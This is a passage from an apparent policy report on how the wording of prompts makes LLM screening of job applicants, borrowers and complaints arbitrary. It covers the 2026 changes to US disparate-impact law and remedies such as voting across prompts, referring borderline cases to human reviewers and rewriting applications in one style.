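The legal pressure to search for such prompts now depends on the kind of decision. For credit in general, federal pressure has largely disappeared. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, published a rule changing Regulation B to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The Bureau had never taken that position before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

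The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision of lenders (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026) and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) describes this as part of a wider change across federal agencies.

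A borrower can still argue in court that the Act itself covers disparate impact. Since 2024, federal judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will agree with the Bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the Bureau's rule. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

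Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims. Someone refused a mortgage because of a prompt that produces a large racial gap therefore still has a federal claim, while someone refused a credit card may not. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so no agency can remove it by changing rules. Agencies can still decline to bring cases, which leaves more enforcement to private claimants.

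Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey has adopted a new disparate-impact rule, and in September the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is essentially applicant 4's objection, and a ruling on it could affect how freely lenders may choose prompts based on their results for different groups.

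In the most closely watched employment case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and none of them hired him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Gao and colleagues describe a June 2026 ruling that left Workday facing class-action claims. The court does not appear to have decided whether the software discriminated.

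If suppliers can be liable in this way, they have a strong reason to test their default prompts, since one change could narrow the gap at hundreds of employers. But showing that a less harmful prompt was available would probably help Mobley less with the age claim than with the race claim. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that an employer can defend a practice that harms older workers by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Under this defence, unlike the test for race and sex, courts need not consider whether the employer could have achieved its goal in a less harmful way.

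## Combining prompts, referring cases and other responses

An organisation may find an accurate prompt with a small gap between groups and still reject people who would have passed under an equally good prompt. It can respond by combining the results of several prompts by vote, passing disputed cases to a person, rewriting every application in one style, or keeping a single prompt and recording the reason for choosing it.

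### Voting among prompts

An employer can take a vote by running each application through several prompts and following the majority. If the prompts ask for scores, the employer can instead average them and apply the cutoff to the average.

Taking a vote across rewordings of a prompt often changes little. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined language models that judge the quality of text. On tasks with two possible answers, 94.7% of verdicts matched the most common verdict across rewordings, so a vote would have changed about one in twenty.

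Whether voting improves accuracy depends on whether the prompts make different mistakes. If three prompts are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) compared groups of one, three and five language-model "experts" on multiple-choice maths questions. Larger groups did better, and groups of three or five did better when the individual answers were more random. A panel of near-identical wordings would therefore probably cost more without being much more accurate.

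Some features of a prompt have so few variants that the organisation can run them all. Three remedies, for example, can appear in only six orders, and a result averaged over all six can't depend on which order the organisation chose. Priest tried this with Jev, the system that returns probabilities. Averaging made almost no difference to the effect of the complainant's wording. Two versions of the same complaint received different monetary decisions in 3.2% of pairs, compared with 3.3% under a single order.

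A majority vote among prompts doesn't necessarily narrow gaps between groups. In the earlier example of ten applicants, prompt A had an adverse impact ratio of 0.25, while B and C each had 0.67. A majority vote among the three advances applicants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which is A's shortlist, so the ratio is again 0.25.

At the prices assumed for the appeal panel, assessing 10,000 applications costs $200 with one prompt and $2,200 with eleven. Explaining the result is harder, because if six prompts produce rejections with four different reasons, the employer has to decide which reasons to give in the letter to the applicant.

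### Fairness corrections that make decisions less stable

An employer may need a vote more after it has reduced a gap between groups. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten versions of a model to predict students' performance, varying only the random seed. The versions mostly agreed about each student. The researchers then applied a standard method for making error rates more equal between groups. The corrected versions were still about equally accurate and had similarly small gaps, but for 20% of the students the prediction was now close to a coin flip.

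On data from Brazilian college entrance exams, corrections reduced the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. However, two of the correction methods made the scores much less stable for about half of the people, which the usual measures do not reveal.

Long and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose one cutoff on a test makes the fewest mistakes but leaves too large a gap between groups. Ruling it out can leave two other cutoffs, one higher and one lower, that are equally accurate and fair. Anyone who scores between them then gets a result that depends on which cutoff the employer picks.

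Averaging 30 corrected models for the Brazilian data, and 17 for a set of American high-school data, made the scores as stable as those of the uncorrected models. The averages also stayed fair in these tests, although the researchers could not prove that they always would. Nobody appears to have checked whether choosing prompts that produce small gaps between groups has the same side effect. An employer could find out by measuring ambiguity before and after the change, and running 30 prompts takes much less computation than training 30 models.

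### Referring disputed cases to a person

A majority vote doesn't help when the answers split almost evenly, because 51 votes against 50 give hardly more reason for a decision than a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain. They train 101 models on different samples of the data, calculate self-consistency for each person, and follow the majority only if self-consistency reaches a chosen threshold. Cases below the threshold go to another process, such as human review. The method is easy to apply to prompts, since Ganesh and colleagues already calculate self-consistency across prompts for individual questions.

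Their examples use a self-consistency threshold of 0.75, which requires more than 75% of the prompts to agree. With ten prompts, a 9–1 split has a self-consistency of 0.80 and passes, but an 8–2 split has 0.64, so the case goes to a person. With a hundred prompts, at least 86 must agree.

The people the system sets aside are often those it would have got wrong. On a dataset for predicting income, single models had an error rate of 17%. With abstention, the error rate was 8% for the people the system made a prediction about, and the majority vote would have been wrong about close to 40% of the rest. But on the well-known reoffending data, almost half of the cases fell below the threshold. Cooper and colleagues accept that some organisations can't refer so many cases, and say the right threshold depends on the context.

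Referral can affect groups differently. On the income data, the system abstained more often for men than for women. On New York mortgage data, abstention lowered the rate of false negatives (positive cases that the model misses) from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for others. The gap between the groups grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points, which Cooper and colleagues still describe as extremely low. They rarely found that the system abstained much more often for one group than for another. Priest cites a 2021 paper by Erik Jones and colleagues, which found that abstaining on uncertain cases can magnify disparities between groups. Priest simulated referring the 20% of complaints about which Jev was least certain and detected no disparity between writing styles, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

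The benefit also depends on the reviewer. Suppose two equally accurate prompts disagree about a set of files, so that each is right about half of them. A reviewer who reads the files independently and is right 70% of the time improves on this by 20 percentage points. If the reviewer instead adopts the system's recommendation for half of the files and reads only the rest, they are right 60% of the time, which halves the benefit. This is a realistic worry because, as described earlier, a model's output swayed people who screened résumés in one experiment, although it hardly affected admissions officers who read each file in full. As in an appeal, reviewers should therefore reach their own view before they see the prompts' answers.

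Referral is the most expensive of the four responses because of the staff time it requires. If 15% of 10,000 applications fall below the threshold, staff have 1,500 files to read. At half an hour per file, that would take one person about 19 weeks.

### Estimating instability without running every alternative

An organisation could save money if it knew in advance which decisions were unstable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* trained a small text classifier to predict, from the prompt and the case, whether the first answer will match the majority. The system runs more prompts only if the classifier predicts a mismatch. This cut the number of model calls by about 60% and reproduced 86% of the decisions that a full vote would have produced. With judging prompts that were not in its training data, the classifier recognised about two-thirds of the cases that needed no further prompts.

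Another approach is to examine how a model behaves around a single case. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, studied language models given extra training on records such as credit data. Models that differed only in details of this training could be equally accurate and still make conflicting predictions for the same case. A model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether its prediction would stay the same after retraining, because even confident predictions sometimes changed.

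Their measure starts from the list of numbers that represents the applicant's file inside the model. The software makes many slightly altered copies of these numbers and records how the model responds:

Local stability = average of f(x′) − average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its answer for the real file, and f(x′) is the probability it assigns to the same answer for an altered copy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its answer for each of two applicants. For the first, it also assigns 0.9 to that answer for every altered copy, so local stability is 0.9. For the second, it assigns 0.9 for half of the copies and 0.5 for the others. The average is 0.7 and the average change is 0.2, so local stability is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The first prediction is more likely to stay the same after retraining, even though both had the same probability for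 the real file.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* applies a similar idea to groups of models and uses the result to decide which cases a person should check. In a test on recognising paraphrases, about 40% of mistakes escaped review with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Ten models did nearly as well as 100. The analysis assumes that the reviewer is always right, so the true benefit would be smaller.

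Neither of these last two methods measures sensitivity to the prompt. Slightly altering the numbers that represent a file is more like changing the application than changing the instructions, and a prediction that stays the same after retraining might still change when the criteria are reordered. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which an employer that buys screening as an online service usually doesn't have. The classifier in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* fits the problem better, but if it wrongly labels an applicant as stable, the decision on that applicant still depends on a single prompt.

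### Rewriting every application in one style

Another response is to rewrite the applicant's text in a standard style before making the decision. Priest tested this on 500 complaints, each written in the 36 styles described earlier. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 versions in one plain, polite and chronological style, with instructions to preserve every fact, and then chose a remedy for each. Jev assessed the same rewritten texts.

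The table shows the gaps between writing styles on Priest's scale of remedies, where no action counts as 0, non-monetary action as 1 and money as 2:

| System and gap | Original wording | One standard style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, college minus high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high minus low status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev, old minus young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, college minus high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

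For GPT-4o-mini, the education gap fell by 94% and the status gap by 87%. A smaller rerun on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm these reductions. For Jev, two of the gaps reversed and were almost as large as before, so a firm that introduced this step without testing it could have started to favour younger complainants.

Individual decisions did not become detectably more stable. Priest measured the average difference in outcome between two versions of the same complaint. It went from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, a change within the range of chance, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. A likely explanation is that the standard version is another paraphrase. Two versions of a complaint may both become plain and polite but still differ in wording, and the system reacts to those differences.

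Priest also had each complaint rewritten in three standard styles and averaged the three outcomes, which reduced this difference by 18–19% compared with the original wording. Much of that reduction may simply come from averaging three answers. Taking a majority vote among the three reduced conflicting monetary decisions only slightly, from 4.1% to 3.6% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

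Rewriting takes only one extra model call, about the same size as the decision itself, and both systems remained almost as sensitive to relevant facts as before. But at least one of the two models that checked the rewrites flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of them. The rewrites also sounded less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable. Some regulators expect firms to notice such vulnerability. Priest therefore recommends keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

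The main limitation for job applicants is that rewriting a résumé does not change the employer's prompt. An applicant who would have passed under another prompt is in the same position after the employer rewrites the résumé.

### Keeping one prompt and recording why

The easiest response is to choose one prompt carefully. Before any applications arrive, the employer writes down the purpose of the decision, the prompts it tested, how each performed and why it chose the one it did. It then uses that prompt for the whole vacancy and changes it only between vacancies, recording the date and reason for each change.

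The reasons have to be honest. "We give experience more weight because the engineer will work alone from the first week" is a real reason. If two prompts differed only in the order of the criteria and performed equally well, the employer should record that it tossed a coin. An invented explanation would make the choice look better supported than it was.

This doesn't help the applicants whose results depend on the prompt. Ambiguity stays the same, and a borderline applicant gets the same rejection every month, which drawing prompts at random would prevent. The gap between groups depends on the chosen prompt, although the employer can choose a prompt partly because its gap is small. The record does prevent a manager from picking a prompt after seeing whom it advances, as long as someone outside the hiring team holds a dated copy. Voting alone doesn't prevent this, because a manager who can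 choose the panel after seeing the results has almost as much power as one who can choose the prompt.

### Whether a panel is just another arbitrary choice

A sceptic could say that this only moves the problem. Instead of a prompt, the employer has to choose a panel, a voting rule and a referral threshold, and each of these has equally defensible alternatives.

In the ten-applicant example, applicants 4, 5, 6 and 7 each pass two of the four prompts, so a vote among all four prompts ties on each of them. The employer could drop one prompt to get an odd number. Dropping D produces A's shortlist, as before, dropping A produces D's, dropping B produces C's, and dropping C produces B's. The employer still has to choose among the same four shortlists, now by deciding which prompt to drop instead of which one to use.

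The voting rule can also matter. Suppose three prompts give an applicant 58, 59 and 75, and the pass mark is 60. The applicant fails by majority vote but passes on the average score, which is 64. Similarly, if the prompts split 8–2 against an applicant, whether a person reads the file depends on whether the threshold is 0.75 or 0.6.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* shows how much such settings can affect a result. It sorted 500 comparisons of AI systems by how consistently a model judged them under eight sets of instructions. The model's judgment was the same under all eight for 26.4% of the comparisons. Another 27.2% had a clear majority, defined as a share of at least 60% without too many ties, and the remaining 46.4% counted as unresolved. These last two figures depend on that definition. The paper also warns that unanimity is easier to reach with five sets of instructions than with eight, so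 the share of unanimous cases depends on how many sets are used.

However, a larger panel does leave fewer people dependent on the choice. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 700 of them get the same decision from every defensible prompt. The others fall into three groups of 100, whose members pass 90%, 70% and 50% of the prompts. Two employers each draw prompts at random from the whole defensible set and assess all 1,000 people. The table shows how many people, on average, get different decisions from the two employers:

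| Share of prompts the applicant passes | One prompt each | Panels of 11 | Panels of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or 0% (700 people) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% (100 people) | 18 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 70% (100 people) | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 50% (100 people) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 64 | 50 |

Voting with 11 prompts settles nearly every case in the 90% group and most of those in the 70% group. It can't settle cases on which the prompts split evenly, and a larger panel wouldn't help. Few real applicants would be at exactly 50%, but there is always a band around it where the outcome depends on which prompts are in the panel. For two panels of 11 to agree about someone at least 95% of the time, about 77% of all defensible prompts have to give that person the same decision. With panels of 101, about 60% is enough.

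The sceptic is therefore right about the people in that band, but the employer still has a reason to use 11 prompts instead of one, because fewer results then depend on its choice of prompts. It has no reason to prefer its 11 prompts to another 11, but that choice affects 64 people, compared with 110 when it chooses a single prompt.

Referral also makes the remaining choice less serious, because the threshold determines who gets a human reading rather than who gets the interview, as the choice of a prompt does. A person just on the wrong side of the threshold still loses something, but the employer can explain why it is there. For example, an employer with time to read 500 files can set the threshold to refer about 500.

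### Stable decisions and better-grounded ones

Agreement among prompts is useful only if it reflects something about the applicant. Cooper and colleagues also tried a version of their method with two rounds of voting. Groups of models vote first, and the system abstains only if the groups' results disagree too much. On the income data, this version abstained less often than the simpler method, but its error rate for the people it decided about was 14% instead of 8%. Voting in groups first produced agreement on many difficult cases that the simpler method would have sent to a person, without adding any information about them.

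Evidence about outcomes can settle disagreements between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes a method that compares the pairs of models that disagree most, using people with known outcomes to whom one model gives a clearly higher probability than the other. It corrects the model that did worse on those people by moving its predictions towards the real outcomes and the average of all the models, and keeps the correction only if it reduces the error. Across four datasets with 25 models each, this cut the rate of disagreement by 90.5% to 99.8%, while voting and averaging left the underlying disagreement unchanged. Compared with averaging the models, accuracy fell by 0.7% on one dataset and rose by up to 2.6% on the others.

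An employer could use the same idea with prompts. In the ten-applicant example, A and B disagree about applicants 4 and 5, both of whom are qualified. If each applicant stands for a tenth of a large pool, the employer could learn from past outcomes that people on whom A and B disagree tend to be qualified. It could then advance everyone whom either prompt accepts. This would raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the employer would need room for six people instead of five. A vote between A and B would tie on applicants 4 and 5. The outcomes are hard to get, though, because an employer that has always used A has never seen how people like applicant 5 perform.

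When outcomes are unavailable, a careful human reading is the next best basis for the decision, because it can find a relevant fact, such as a project that shows the skill in question. Rejection by seven of eleven prompts is weaker evidence, because all eleven run on the same model.

None of these methods catches a mistake that occurs under every prompt. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) therefore checks agreement against known answers, counting how often a model chooses the same answer in all eight presentations of a question and how often those unanimous answers are correct. An employer can do something similar by having a person read a random sample of the applications rejected under every prompt. If the reviewer keeps finding good candidates with career breaks among them, the prompts are consistently producing the same error, and changing the panel will not fix it.
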